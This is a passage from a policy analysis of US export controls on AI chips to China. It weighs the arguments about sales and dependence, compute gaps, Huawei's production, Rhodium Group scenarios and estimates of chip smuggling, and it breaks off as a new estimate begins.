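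Sales also pay for research. Ron Wright, who co-founded a coalition of AI businesses, argues in the Washington Examiner's *America won’t win the AI race by ceding markets* (2026) that losing large markets leaves US companies less money to develop their next products. The America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China* gives figures for the whole semiconductor industry. US buyers accounted for 19.2% of world demand in 2024, but US companies held about half of the market and made roughly three-quarters of their sales abroad.

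AI chip sales depend less on foreign buyers than those figures suggest. The institute puts the 2026 spending commitments of the five largest US AI infrastructure developers at $660–690 billion, which means many of the biggest customers are in the United States. As long as chips remain as scarce as CNAS found them in May, Nvidia can probably find other buyers for most of the chips it doesn't sell to China. The revenue argument would be much stronger if supply caught up with demand.

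The boldest argument for selling chips is that sales keep China dependent. Triolo's *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework* recounts that David Sacks, who advised Trump on AI, and Huang both argued for selling China less advanced chips so that its developers would stay "addicted" to parts of the US AI "stack" (the chips, software and models that work together). In Sacks's view, trying to keep an absolute lead gives Chinese industry a huge incentive to replace US products and then compete with them abroad. In November 2026, Trump defended limited sales as a way to keep Beijing dependent, according to *Trump Backs Limited AI Chip Sales to China Despite Security Concerns* (Davis, 2026), a summary of a Wired report. White House officials said the more advanced Blackwell and Rubin chips would stay off-limits.

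Making this argument in public may have undermined it. Triolo reports that Beijing reacted badly to the talk of addiction and probably told Chinese companies not to buy the H20. Emily Harding of CSIS said some US policymakers also felt misled by the idea that sales would hold back China's chip industry, according to EconoTimes' *Emily Harding says US chip exports to China need closer scrutiny* (2026).

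The value of China's dependence on American chips also varies with how quickly AI develops. According to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a research note from 2 December 2026, Huang and others who favour sales see AI that helps build its successors as another step in AI's normal development. That would give the United States years to benefit from China's reliance on its chips. If such AI soon makes a lead decisive, as Amodei and many China hawks expect, leverage that takes ten years to build would come too late.

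### How CUDA ties developers to Nvidia

The dependence argument needs a reason why a Chinese company that uses Nvidia's chips today would find it hard to leave tomorrow. The usual answer is CUDA, Nvidia's own software for programming its chips. It ties developers to the company in several steps:

1. A researcher writes a model in PyTorch, a free programming library, using general commands such as "multiply these two tables of numbers".
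2. On an Nvidia chip, PyTorch passes each command to CUDA, which has a large collection of ready-made routines tuned to Nvidia's hardware.
3. CUDA turns the routine into instructions that only Nvidia's chips can carry out.
4. Developers who want more speed write their own CUDA routines, fitted to the memory and arithmetic units of a particular Nvidia chip.
5. Other users publish tools, corrections and tutorials for the same system, so newcomers choose Nvidia too.

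A company that moves to Huawei's chips can keep most of its PyTorch code. But it needs a Huawei version of every routine that code relies on, and it has to rewrite any it wrote itself. It also has to check that the results match, because small differences in rounding can spoil a training run that lasts weeks. The America First Policy Institute describes PyTorch as built on top of CUDA, which overstates the tie, since PyTorch also runs on AMD's chips and several others. Much of the lock-in to Nvidia comes from the years spent tuning the routines beneath PyTorch.

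The cost of switching away from CUDA is largely fixed, so it matters less to a big buyer. If rewriting software took $30 million of engineers' time, switching would quadruple the bill for a company buying $10 million of chips but add only 1% for one buying $3 billion. Tencent, ByteDance and Alibaba place orders on the larger scale. The cost of switching is therefore least likely to deter the companies that would buy most of the chips.

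Supporters of sales can reply that even these companies rely on a wider community for staff and free software. Huang points out that nearly half of the world's AI developers are in China. If they all learned Huawei's tools, they would write the missing routines, and switching would become easier for customers outside China too.

The America First Policy Institute uses mobile phone standards to show how wide use can beat better engineering. Around 2000, the European standard, GSM, competed with an American one, CDMA. CDMA was technically better, but more companies adopted GSM, which had over 90% of the market by 2014. The institute concludes that the United States should spread its AI technology quickly, but it wants exports to exclude Chinese companies and suggests that the government could require location verification to stop diversion. The platform argument is easier to accept in this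 form, because a data centre in Brazil or India adds users to the US system without adding to China's computing power.

Wright similarly argues that Chinese cloud companies compete in these countries by offering hardware, cloud services and software as a cheap package. They have committed about $84 billion to AI infrastructure through 2027. But the parts of a package can come from different countries. The institute worries that over 40% of African smartphone users now have Chinese AI models by default, because the phone maker Transsion installs them. That is a loss for US model developers, but the models may still run on Nvidia chips.

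### The dispute over the diffusion rule

US policy towards these other countries was at the centre of the fight over the AI diffusion rule, which the Biden administration published in January 2025, a week before it left office. The rule sorted the world into three groups:

- **Close allies:** Buyers in 18 countries, such as Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan, faced few limits.
- **Most other countries:** Ordinary buyers in each country could together import chips with a total processing performance of 790 million between 2025 and 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Data centre operators that BIS had approved could import more.
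- **Countries under a US arms embargo:** BIS would normally refuse licences for China, Russia and the others, as it already did.

The limits on the middle group were meant to make it harder for China to get chips through other countries and to keep most of the world's AI computing power in the United States and its closest allies. Approved US cloud companies, for example, had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States and could put no more than 7% in any one country in the middle group.

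Five technology trade groups objected to the rule before they had seen its text. In SIIA's *Proposed Export Controls on Advanced AI Chips and Compute Framework* (2024), a letter to the White House dated 20 December, they warned that country caps would hand important markets to China, because governments in Asia, Latin America and the Middle East might think Washington was holding back their development and turn to Chinese suppliers. They also thought the caps impractical, because exporters would have to add up worldwide sales, including those of their foreign competitors. They doubted that BIS had the staff to run a global licensing system. They complained that the administration had not consulted them properly and had classed the rule as "not economically significant", although the threshold for significance was only $200 million.

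The Biden administration answered some of this when it published the rule. Orders of up to about 1,700 advanced chips needed no licence and did not count towards a country's cap, an exemption the administration said covered the great majority of orders. Countries that signed agreements with Washington could double their caps. Huawei was also poorly placed to take over the market. Even in 2026 its output is a tiny fraction of US production, and Chinese customers want most of it.

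Defenders had weaker answers to the other complaints. BIS was short of staff, as Hammond and Grunewald had shown the previous April. The country groups were also hard to explain to governments in the middle group. Portugal, a founding member of NATO, was in that group, and the America First Policy Institute calls that placement arbitrary.

The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. BIS said the rule would have stifled innovation with burdensome requirements and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Trade groups had raised largely the same objections.

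The withdrawal ended the caps but did not stop chips from being diverted through other countries. The America First Policy Institute, which welcomed the decision, later complained that exports to the Gulf states were rigorously reviewed while large shipments to Malaysia faced almost no scrutiny, even though Malaysia was a hub for diversion. It proposed basing reviews on the size of the order and the risk of diversion in the buyer's country. That would also sort countries into groups, but by risk instead of closeness to Washington. In November 2026 BIS moved in this direction by requiring licences for Malaysia and four other countries.

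### Controls as one part of a larger policy

Other critics accept some limits on chips for China but think Washington relies on them too heavily. ChinaFile's *New Export Controls on Chinese Semiconductors May Prove Self-Defeating* (2022), published three weeks before the first AI chip rules, warned that blanket bans on existing chipmaking technology would hurt US companies and do little to stop Chinese firms from innovating. It urged the government to advance the technological frontier instead.

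Wessner (2026) takes a more moderate position in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, a CSIS study published on 21 September. He argues that controls can delay China's progress but cannot secure lasting US leadership, and that the government should combine targeted restrictions with sustained investment in innovation at home. He has made the same argument to Congress, saying that the United States also has to earn its lead by strengthening its own capabilities. *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, a 2025 CSIS paper he co-wrote, accepts that withholding the best chips makes sense for national security.

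Few supporters of controls would dispute that controls only delay, but they disagree with Wessner about how useful a delay is. Many expect the next few years to be decisive, while he focuses on leadership over a longer period, in which a delay helps only if the United States uses the time to move ahead.

*Export Controls and Export Promotion*, published early in Trump's second term by the AI governance research group GovAI, described US strategy as strengthening the AI industry at home and keeping key resources from China. It proposed adding "strategic promotion" as a third part. The government would help pay for data centres in countries that matter to US security and train people there to use AI. It would also sign trade agreements that favour trusted US suppliers and set strict security standards. Like Huang, GovAI wants US technology to become the international default, but it would pursue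 this while keeping the controls on China.

The Trump administration started something similar in July 2025. Under its American AI Exports Program, groups of companies offer other countries a full package of chips, data centres, models and applications, with government finance and diplomatic support. The America First Policy Institute thinks the programme needs more dedicated funding and suggests reserving up to a quarter of the financing limits of two federal agencies, or about $75 billion. That is roughly a ninth of what the five largest US developers plan to spend in 2026, although the agencies usually pay for only part of a project.

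### Triolo's case for a moving limit

Paul Triolo, a technology specialist at the Asia Society who also advises companies as a consultant, thinks the controls have spread far beyond their original purpose. In autumn 2022 Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, described the policy as a "small yard" with a "high fence", meaning strict protection for a few critical technologies. But he also wanted the largest possible lead over China in fields from chips and AI to biotechnology and green energy. Triolo argues that this extended the controls to whole supply chains.

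He gives the definition of an "advanced" chip as an example. The October 2022 rules set the threshold for processors at the 16/14-nanometre generation, when the leading factories were already producing at 7 and 5 nanometres. He would move it to 3 or 2 nanometres. He also wants to lift all controls on memory chips and the tools for making them. In his view, they have held back production by Samsung and SK Hynix in China during a worldwide shortage, and have turned Chinese memory factories into testing grounds for Chinese toolmakers.

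The costs he describes fall mostly on companies that sell chipmaking tools, and he cites a 2024 New York Fed study that found significant costs for US firms. A more recent survey by the US-China Business Council suggests that US exporters in general face similar losses. Imran Khalid writes in *America's China Licensing Regime Now Helps Beijing* (2026) that 82% of the surveyed firms with delayed licences knew of a Chinese or other foreign supplier ready to take the order. When such a supplier exists, refusing a licence costs a US company the sale without keeping the product from China. But the survey covered many kinds of goods, and advanced AI chips are the product for which China has the fewest substitutes.

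For AI chips, Triolo wants a sliding scale, a limit that rises as technology improves. Suppose the best US chip doubles in speed with each generation, and China may buy chips up to a third as fast as today's best. After three generations, the best chip is eight times as fast. Under a fixed limit, China could then buy only chips up to one twenty-fourth as fast as the best, so the policy would have become much harsher without anyone deciding to tighten it. A sliding limit would stay at a third of the best chip's speed.

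The sliding scale preserves the ratio between the two countries, but it lets the power of China's chips grow eightfold. That is acceptable if the main goal is to keep the United States ahead, but harder to accept if the worry is a particular danger, such as AI that can break into power grids, because that danger depends on what a model can do, regardless of whether an American model can do more.

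The scale's effect also depends on which chips count as cutting-edge. Triolo suggests including only Nvidia's Rubin generation, due in late 2026, or even only the Feynman chips planned for 2028. That could allow sales of Blackwell chips, which the House committee's June text would have banned. He would also stop spending enforcement money on smuggled A100s, A800s and H200s. He calls the H200 outdated, and it is by Nvidia's standards. But an older Nvidia chip can still be far better than anything China makes in large numbers, and what a sale would add to China's capabilities depends on that comparison.

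Triolo's complaint that the government did no cost-benefit analysis for the October 2022 controls is harder to answer. He says their supporters still cannot say credibly what security gains offset the costs, and he knows of no military that has gained a decisive new capability from generative AI. He also says there is no evidence that DeepSeek works directly for the Chinese government, which contradicts the State Department statement quoted in the July 2025 letter. To keep the rules current with the technology, he proposes a permanent panel of industry advisers and regular reviews of the limits. The panel would know the technology well, but many of its members would probably work for companies that want to sell more.

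### Critics of the chokepoint idea

*AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), from the London institute Chatham House, questions whether chips are still a chokepoint. It accepts that hardware almost entirely determined computing power during the Cold War, but argues that AI developers can now make up for missing chips with better algorithms and model designs, and points to DeepSeek's cheap but highly competitive models. It adds that countries also gain from using AI widely, and that smaller models are often good enough for this.

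Chips still matter when algorithms improve. Once a method is public, a US developer with ten times as many chips can use it too, and the gap in computing power remains. The argument that better algorithms make chips less important works best for tasks where performance has an upper limit. If a small model can already sort a factory's invoices perfectly, a rival gains nothing by using a larger one.

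Chatham House would keep export controls but add other measures. Governments could limit the computing power used for training, check who uses the most capable systems through the cloud, and restrict what users may ask a model and how often. Chatham House thinks China would find it much harder to get around all of these at once. But the first two measures still rely on control of compute, and the restriction on queries cannot work for models that people download and run on their own machines.

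The institute also worries that US policy changes too often for allied companies in the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan to plan around. Trump scrapped Biden's diffusion rule, which the institute considers the fullest expression of the chokepoint idea, and allowed H200 sales while Congress pushed for tighter controls. Chatham House advises other countries to be careful about relying on AI systems they do not control, which is nearly the opposite of what Huang and GovAI hope they will do.

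Some writers think the controls are really meant to preserve US dominance. The Internet Governance Project (2026), a university research group, says American politicians are so fixated on holding back China's digital development that they have forgotten how the United States came to lead. Khalid, in Foreign Policy In Focus, calls the controls a bet on preserving technological dominance. Triolo suspects that they serve mainly to slow China's economy.

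The supporters' own words are some evidence for this. American Compass put "Protecting American AI Dominance" in a title, and a January 2025 order by Trump made it official policy to sustain and enhance that dominance. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* describes a change under Biden, whose administration saw export controls as an underused way to slow China's development of advanced AI. Supporters would reply that a lead in AI is itself a matter of security. That may be right, but it makes the policy hard to limit, because almost any commercial success in China could then count as a threat.

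### Beijing's view

Chinese experts make the same accusation in Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026). The Communist Party controls the newspaper, and Chinese ministries have objected to the chip rules in similar terms since 2022. The experts say US officials are stretching the meaning of national security and used the Huang scandal as a pretext for controls they had long wanted. They are right that the campaign came before the scandal, and Scissors and Wong openly urged Congress to use the opportunity.

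But the Chinese government also treats some goods as strategic. Xi Jinping has told the country to keep core technologies in its own hands, and China uses its control of rare earths much as the US uses its control of chips. According to Triolo, a senior trade official said in October 2025 that China could not allow its rare earths to come back in missile guidance systems. Triolo thinks China is trying to restrict military buyers, while the US controls extend far into civilian industry.

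He also blames the chip controls for China's decision in April 2025 to require licences for exports of seven rare earths and magnets. China acted two days after Trump announced sweeping tariffs, which were probably the more immediate cause. The link between export controls and retaliation is clearer in a later case. On 29 September 2025, Washington extended its controls to subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies. Ten days later, China threatened to control products made anywhere in the world with its rare earths, and the United States then suspended its new rule for a year. Export controls can therefore provoke retaliation as well as reduce sales, and neither Feith's five steps nor the H20 letter includes this harm.

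### What each position means for chips sold to China

The critics' policies on chips for China differ more than their shared objections suggest:

| Position | Policy on AI chips for China |
|---|---|
| Huang and Sacks | Sell less advanced chips and give US buyers the best ones first |
| Dalton (R Street Institute) | Lift restrictions on more advanced chips as well |
| America First Policy Institute | Sell to the rest of the world, but not to China |
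| GovAI | Keep the controls and promote US chips elsewhere |
| Wessner | Withhold the most advanced chips and invest more at home |
| Triolo | Sell chips below a limit that rises with the technology |
| Chatham House | Keep controls as one of several layers |
| Chinese government | Oppose US controls and move to Chinese chips |

Rhodium Group has estimated what a looser and a stricter policy would do to the US lead in computing power. In its looser scenario, Chinese companies rent US chips through large American cloud providers. In the stricter one, Washington cracks down on smuggling and remote access and withdraws the H200 licences. The figures show how many times more compute the United States would have than Chinese firms:

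| | 2027 | 2030, if China's chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser policy | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Stricter policy | 12 | 17 | 5 |

The stricter policy gives the United States a bigger lead in every column. Supporters of sales would object that strict controls make China's chip production grow faster. But even if strict controls led to fast growth and looser ones to slow growth, the US lead in 2030 would be fivefold under both policies, and the lead in 2027 would be larger under the stricter one. On these numbers, the dependence argument holds only if sales bring a benefit that arrives after 2030 or that a count of chips leaves out, such as the power to cut off Chinese customers in a crisis.

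## Whether limits on chips hold back Chinese AI

Keeping chips from China makes sense only if less computing power means weaker AI. People who favour sales doubt that it does, and they expect sales to keep China reliant on US chips. There is now a fair amount of evidence on both points, though some of it is easy to misread.

### The gap in computing power

China's largest AI data centres are small by US standards. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) of the research group Epoch AI examined a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia that is probably one of the largest in China. They estimated its computing power in four steps:

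1. They bought satellite images and counted the cooling units on each building.
2. From the type, size and number of units, they worked out how much heat each building can shed, and so how much power its computers can use. They left out one group of buildings that had too little cooling for AI chips.
3. They estimated when each building began operating and assumed that Huawei had filled it with the chips it was selling four months earlier.
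4. They converted the total into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same computing power. Huawei's Ascend 910C counts as about 0.76 of an H100.

Huawei's Horinger campus has an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents of computing power, with a 90% confidence range of 36,000 to 141,000. The type of chip is the least certain part of the estimate, because satellite images show the cooling towers but not what is in the racks. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much computing power, and would still have about eight times as much if Horinger were at the top of the range. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the campus will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028.

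The compute gap between the United States and China is smaller than the gap between their largest sites. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the US advantage at nine to one. Dan Wang puts it at about seven to one in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, published in November 2026.

Export controls are only part of the reason China has less compute than the United States. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* says that Chinese AI companies, especially start-ups, also have less money than American ones. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. So the United States would probably have more compute even if China could buy any chip it wanted. But the controls may also be holding down Chinese budgets, since companies have little reason to budget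 for chips they cannot get.

### The gap in models

Chinese models are much closer to US ones than the chip figures suggest. Brookings put the lag at "several months or more" in April 2026, and Wang put it at six to nine months in November. The gap looks even smaller by other measures. The Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* cites a research institute's finding that Anthropic's best model was 2.7% ahead of its Chinese counterpart. In the Rhodium Group study *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) rate China as level with the G7 countries and their partners in AI models, but say that the G7 group dominates in semiconductors.

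Gaps in test scores can be misleading when the best models get nearly everything right. A model that scores 93% is only three points behind one that scores 96%, but it makes 75% more mistakes. Measuring the gap in months avoids this problem, because it shows how long Chinese developers take to reach a level US developers have already reached.

### Why a large chip gap can produce a short lag

A country with a seventh of the compute and models only six to nine months behind might seem to show that chips hardly matter. But AI improves so fast that even a large disadvantage in compute may amount to a short delay. If compute were the only difference between two developers, the lag would be roughly

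$$\text{lag in months} = 12 \times \frac{\log(\text{compute ratio})}{\log(\text{yearly growth})}$$

Suppose the effective compute behind the best models, which counts more chips, better chips and better methods together, grows tenfold a year. A developer with a seventh of the leader's compute would then reach each level of effective compute about 10 months after the leader. One with a fourteenth would be about 14 months behind, so doubling the disadvantage adds less than four months. If growth were threefold a year, the developer with a seventh of the compute would be about 21 months behind.

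The tenfold rate is only an illustration, and no single developer has all of its country's chips. Still, the example shows that chips can matter a great deal even when the lag is six to nine months.

Compute also determines how much a country can use its models. If two countries have equally good models, the one with seven times the chips can run about seven times as many copies. Parrack argues that this advantage will grow as AI improves, because the extra copies can do research and run experiments in parallel, or work across the economy and the military.

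Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its compute while US companies do not. If five US companies split seven units of compute equally, each has 1.4 units, not much more than a Chinese national project with one unit. Pooling would help China train a leading model, but it would not give China more chips to run it.

### What Chinese developers lack, and how they make up for it

Leaders of China's technology industry have cited the compute gap in playing down hopes of overtaking the United States, according to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026). They have an interest in saying so if they want state money or looser US rules, but their companies have worked hard to get US chips.

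Parekh (2026), in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, attributes the closeness of Chinese models to US ones to smuggled Nvidia chips, Nvidia chips rented in other countries, and the outputs of US models. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian report based on the South China Morning Post, cites a forecast that Chinese companies would have remote access to the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The forecast came out a month before BIS restricted such rentals. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, estimate that restricted Nvidia chips using more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China, almost nine times Epoch AI's estimate of the power used by the Horinger campus.

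Chinese developers have been using a lot of US chips, so the quality of their models is poor evidence that China can do without those chips. The models' quality does show that the controls, as enforced until November 2026, did not keep Chinese developers far behind.

### DeepSeek as evidence

The best-known example used to argue against the importance of chips is DeepSeek's R1, a model that reasons at length before answering. R1 matched the most advanced US models in February 2025, according to the institute cited by the Washington Examiner. DeepSeek had trained the model R1 was built on with about 2,000 H800 chips, a slightly weakened version of Nvidia's H100.

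R1 showed that skilled engineers could do a lot with a few thousand good chips. But Nvidia made those chips and was allowed to sell them to China until BIS tightened the rule in October 2023, so R1 is weak evidence of how Chinese developers would manage under the later rules or with Huawei's chips.

CNAS (2025) agreed that DeepSeek's methods were efficient but denied that this made compute less important. Developers still need chips to train the best models, to run them for large numbers of users, and to do the experiments that lead to more efficient methods. CNAS expected the gap between US and Chinese models to widen as the controls took effect. The evidence since then is mixed. The models were nearly tied in February 2025, and a lag of six to nine months suggests that the gap has widened, but a 2.7% difference in test scores suggests that it hasn't widened much.

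DeepSeek's attempt to use Chinese chips is better evidence on this point. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its next model, R2, on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from engineers Huawei sent, and went back to Nvidia. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, also says that using Huawei's chips delayed the model. At that time, DeepSeek was also still running most of its inference on Western hardware.

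### Copying the outputs of US models

Distillation lets a developer skip much of the costly trial and error behind another company's model. In *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, Fedasiuk (2026) uses the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, to argue for measures against distillation. Anthropic, whose models compete with Chinese ones, wants the US government to disrupt distillation while also tightening controls on compute.

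Copying another developer's model weakens the case for relying on chip limits alone, because the copier gets some of the benefit of compute that the other developer paid for. Copying is less useful for taking the lead, since the better model has to exist first. It also does not help a country run more instances of a model. If US developers managed to stop the copying, Chinese developers would need more chips to keep up.

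In November 2026 the US government and US developers acted against smuggling, rentals and distillation at the same time. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind as a result. Parekh gives the same figure and puts the earlier lag at three to six months. In the example above, doubling the compute gap would increase the lag by about that much. But the nine-month figure is a forecast, and the effect will take time to show because developers spend months training a model.

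### What happened when Washington allowed sales

The argument that chip sales keep China dependent assumes that China will buy the chips. In 2025, its largest technology companies reportedly placed huge orders for H20s, but the government discouraged them from buying.

Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* notes that Nvidia sold no H20s in China in its second quarter, an often-cited figure that is weaker evidence on this point than it seems. The US government was blocking sales for most of that quarter, which ended in late July 2025, only about two weeks after Washington said it would allow them again. Triolo's account of Beijing's reaction to the talk of "addiction" is better evidence, as is Feith's report that no H200s had reached China by April 2026.

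Chinese suppliers have taken over much of the market. Huawei and Cambricon, another Chinese chip designer, are set to dominate sales of AI server chips in China, according to *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* reports that analysts expect Chinese chips to reach that share. Huawei's Eric Xu has said that the company's chips already outsell Nvidia's in China, according to the Russian ServerNews report *Глава Huawei*.

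Market shares like these can make China look more independent than it is. They may leave out smuggled chips, and they don't include chips that Chinese companies rent in Malaysia, which are outside China's home market. Chinese companies were expected to rent more compute in 2026 than Huawei was estimated to produce that year. Chinese developers still depend heavily on Nvidia, but much of the Nvidia hardware they rely on is now in other countries.

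Beijing's response is a serious problem for the dependence argument. If the Chinese government tells companies to buy Huawei's chips, Huawei has a protected market whether or not Washington allows sales. SemiAnalysis points out that China pushed Google out in the 2010s partly to build up its own industry. Supporters of sales could reply that Beijing might relent if Washington offered better chips and stopped boasting about addiction, though better chips would also do more for Chinese AI.

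### How many chips Huawei can make, and how good they are

A Huawei executive said in 2025 that Chinese chip firms had largely overcome the US limits on compute. Estimates of Huawei's production suggest otherwise. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated how much computing power Huawei and Nvidia would produce each year, in H100-equivalents:

| | Huawei | Nvidia | Huawei's output compared with Nvidia's |
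|---|---|---|---|
| 2026, with memory from all sources | 880,000 | 23 million | Under 4% |
| 2028, with only Chinese high-bandwidth memory | About 1 million | Nearly 100 million | About 1% |
| 2030, if Chinese memory output grows very fast | 12–18 million | No estimate | 12–18% of Nvidia's 2028 output |

The estimate for 2026 is higher than the 1–2% of US production that Feith quoted in June. By the higher estimate, the 879,000 chips approved for China by May would roughly match Huawei's output for the year if most were H200s. McGuire calculated that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more than its own factories could produce until at least 2028 or 2029.

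Huawei is mainly short of high-bandwidth memory. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks of it before US controls took effect in December 2024. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026, so Huawei's output could fall relative to Nvidia's by 2028 even as Chinese memory production grows. About half of Huawei's 2026 chips avoid the shortage by using slower memory, which limits them mainly to reading prompts rather than writing answers.

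Even these estimates may be too generous for the near term. Epoch AI assumes that two Chinese memory makers will supply enough high-bandwidth memory for about 240,000 of Huawei's chips in 2026. In late November, *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported that no Chinese manufacturer was yet making the memory in volume. Huawei is shipping such memory under its own name but has not said who makes it.

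Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the arithmetic speed of the H100, which Nvidia released in 2022. The gap is smaller for inference, where memory bandwidth matters more. The better version of the 950 offers the same memory bandwidth per dollar as Nvidia's B300 if they sell for $20,000 and $40,000, as Epoch AI assumes. Huawei makes up for weak chips by linking large numbers of them, and it plans a system of 8,192 chips for late 2026 and one of 15,488 for late 2027. However, data in systems this large has to reach distant chips through shared connections that may be congested.

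### What the controls added to China's own programme

China was trying to build its own chip industry long before the first US controls on AI chips. In 2014 it published a national plan to lead every part of the chip supply chain by 2030 and set up a $26.1 billion investment fund, according to Contrary Research's *Drawing Geopolitical Boundaries*. Huawei released CANN, its equivalent of Nvidia's CUDA software, in 2018. China would therefore probably continue this effort even if the US lifted the controls.

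The controls did give Huawei customers it would otherwise have struggled to win. *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*, an October 2025 article from the AI model host Hugging Face, says Chinese chips had begun to run popular models and were starting to train some. Epoch AI describes how this could build on itself. Chinese developers who cannot get enough Nvidia chips move work to Huawei's Ascend chips and find faults in the CANN software that supports them. Huawei fixes the faults, the chips become easier to use, and more developers switch. Nvidia improved its software in much the same way, by working with the leading US developers.

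Huawei's CANN software is still years behind Nvidia's CUDA, and Chinese developers choose Nvidia chips when they can. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that developers will prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years.

How much the extra customers help Huawei depends on how many chips it can make. In 2026 it doesn't have enough memory to meet demand, so losing some customers to Nvidia would probably not reduce its sales much. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia could have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei's Chinese suppliers can provide in 2026, but only 11 times as much in 2028. As the shortage eases, customers and software will matter more. The dependence argument is therefore weak for the next year or two but becomes stronger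 towards the end of the decade.

### The Rhodium Group's scenarios

Rhodium Group's looser and stricter scenarios both track how the compute installed in the United States changes relative to all the compute Chinese firms can use, including what they rent.

Strict enforcement of the chip limits would give the US 12 times China's compute in 2027, instead of six times. Chinese factories cannot make up for the lost chips that quickly, so the size of the US advantage that year depends largely on US policy. By 2030 they might be able to, so under strict enforcement the US could have anywhere from five to 17 times China's compute.

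These ratios are easier to compare when turned upside down. If US compute in 2030 is 100 units, and is the same under both policies, China has:

| | Chinese production grows slowly | Chinese production grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Looser policy | 20 | 33 |
| Stricter policy | 6 | 20 |

Access to US chips and fast growth in domestic production each add about 14 units to China's total. Under the stricter policy, China makes most of its own supply, so the success of its factories affects the ratio far more than under the looser policy.

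Under the looser policy, Chinese firms would rent some of the extra 14 units from American companies. Washington could therefore cut off their access to those units, but the firms would keep any models they had already trained.

In Rhodium's fast-growth case, China has a fifth of US compute in 2030 with little access to US chips. That looks optimistic for China beside Epoch AI's estimates. In Epoch AI's most generous case, Huawei's output in 2030 is only 12–18% of what Nvidia will make in 2028, and China's output in earlier years would have been much smaller. The two estimates are not directly comparable, because Epoch AI leaves out other Chinese chipmakers and Nvidia sells many of its chips outside the United States. But if Epoch AI is closer to the truth, strict enforcement would leave the United States with closer to 17 times China's compute than five times.

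Both scenarios assume that Washington stops smuggling and unregulated rentals, which it has not managed so far. Rhodium Group thinks the most likely result is an inconsistent policy somewhere between the two, with Washington wary of Chinese retaliation and Beijing continuing to build its own industry.

### What evidence would change minds

Some of the disagreement is about the future of AI, which current data cannot settle. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) quotes Dylan Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis, as expecting the restrictions to help China win in the long term "unless AI does something in the short-term". Two people could accept every figure above and still want opposite policies if one expects AI to transform research by 2028 and the other not until 2040.

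Other evidence should arrive sooner. If enforcement tightens and the gap in compute doubles in 2027, Chinese models should fall a few months further behind. If the models keep pace even though smuggling, rentals and distillation have clearly declined, chips matter less than supporters of controls thought.

They would also have to reconsider if a Chinese developer trained a leading model entirely on Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by the delivery company Meituan that it trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 Chinese chips. If true, that would be a big step beyond DeepSeek's failed attempt, although the number of weights does not measure a model's quality. Large-scale production of Chinese high-bandwidth memory before 2028 would also weaken their case, because it would shorten the period in which controls can work.

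The most useful evidence for supporters of sales would be how Huawei fares when Nvidia's chips are freely available in China. Sales have not held Huawei back if it still sells every chip it can make, and there is no dependence to preserve if Beijing keeps rejecting Nvidia's chips. The dependence argument would gain the support it now lacks if Chinese companies bought H200s in large numbers and Huawei then cut its production plans, or if developers who had started using Huawei's CANN software went back to Nvidia's CUDA.

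## Whether the controls can be enforced

Strict chip limits achieve little unless the US government can enforce them. The November 2026 rule deals with chip rentals. Enforcement against smuggling is harder to judge because nobody knows how many chips have already got through.

### Estimates of smuggled chips

When IAPS first studied chip smuggling, it had few cases to examine. Grunewald and Aird (2023), in *AI chip smuggling into China*, expected hundreds of controlled chips to reach China that year, with a 95% range of 25 to 5,000. If smugglers attempted large-scale operations and met no new countermeasures, they might bring in 5,500 chips in 2025, with a range of 150 to 200,000. Grunewald and Aird thought the largest quantities would come through front companies that ran real cloud businesses outside China.

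Within two years those figures looked far too low. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a CNAS working paper by Grunewald and Fist (2025), estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024 alone, though the number could be as low as 10,000 or as high as several hundred thousand. Grunewald and Fist relied mainly on reports from six news outlets to estimate how many dealers in China sold banned chips and how many chips each sold in a year. As a check, they searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The sellers' stated stocks implied a total of about 100,000 H100s, though some of the listings were probably fake.

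The most detailed estimate is Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), published in April, which approaches the total from both ends of the trade:

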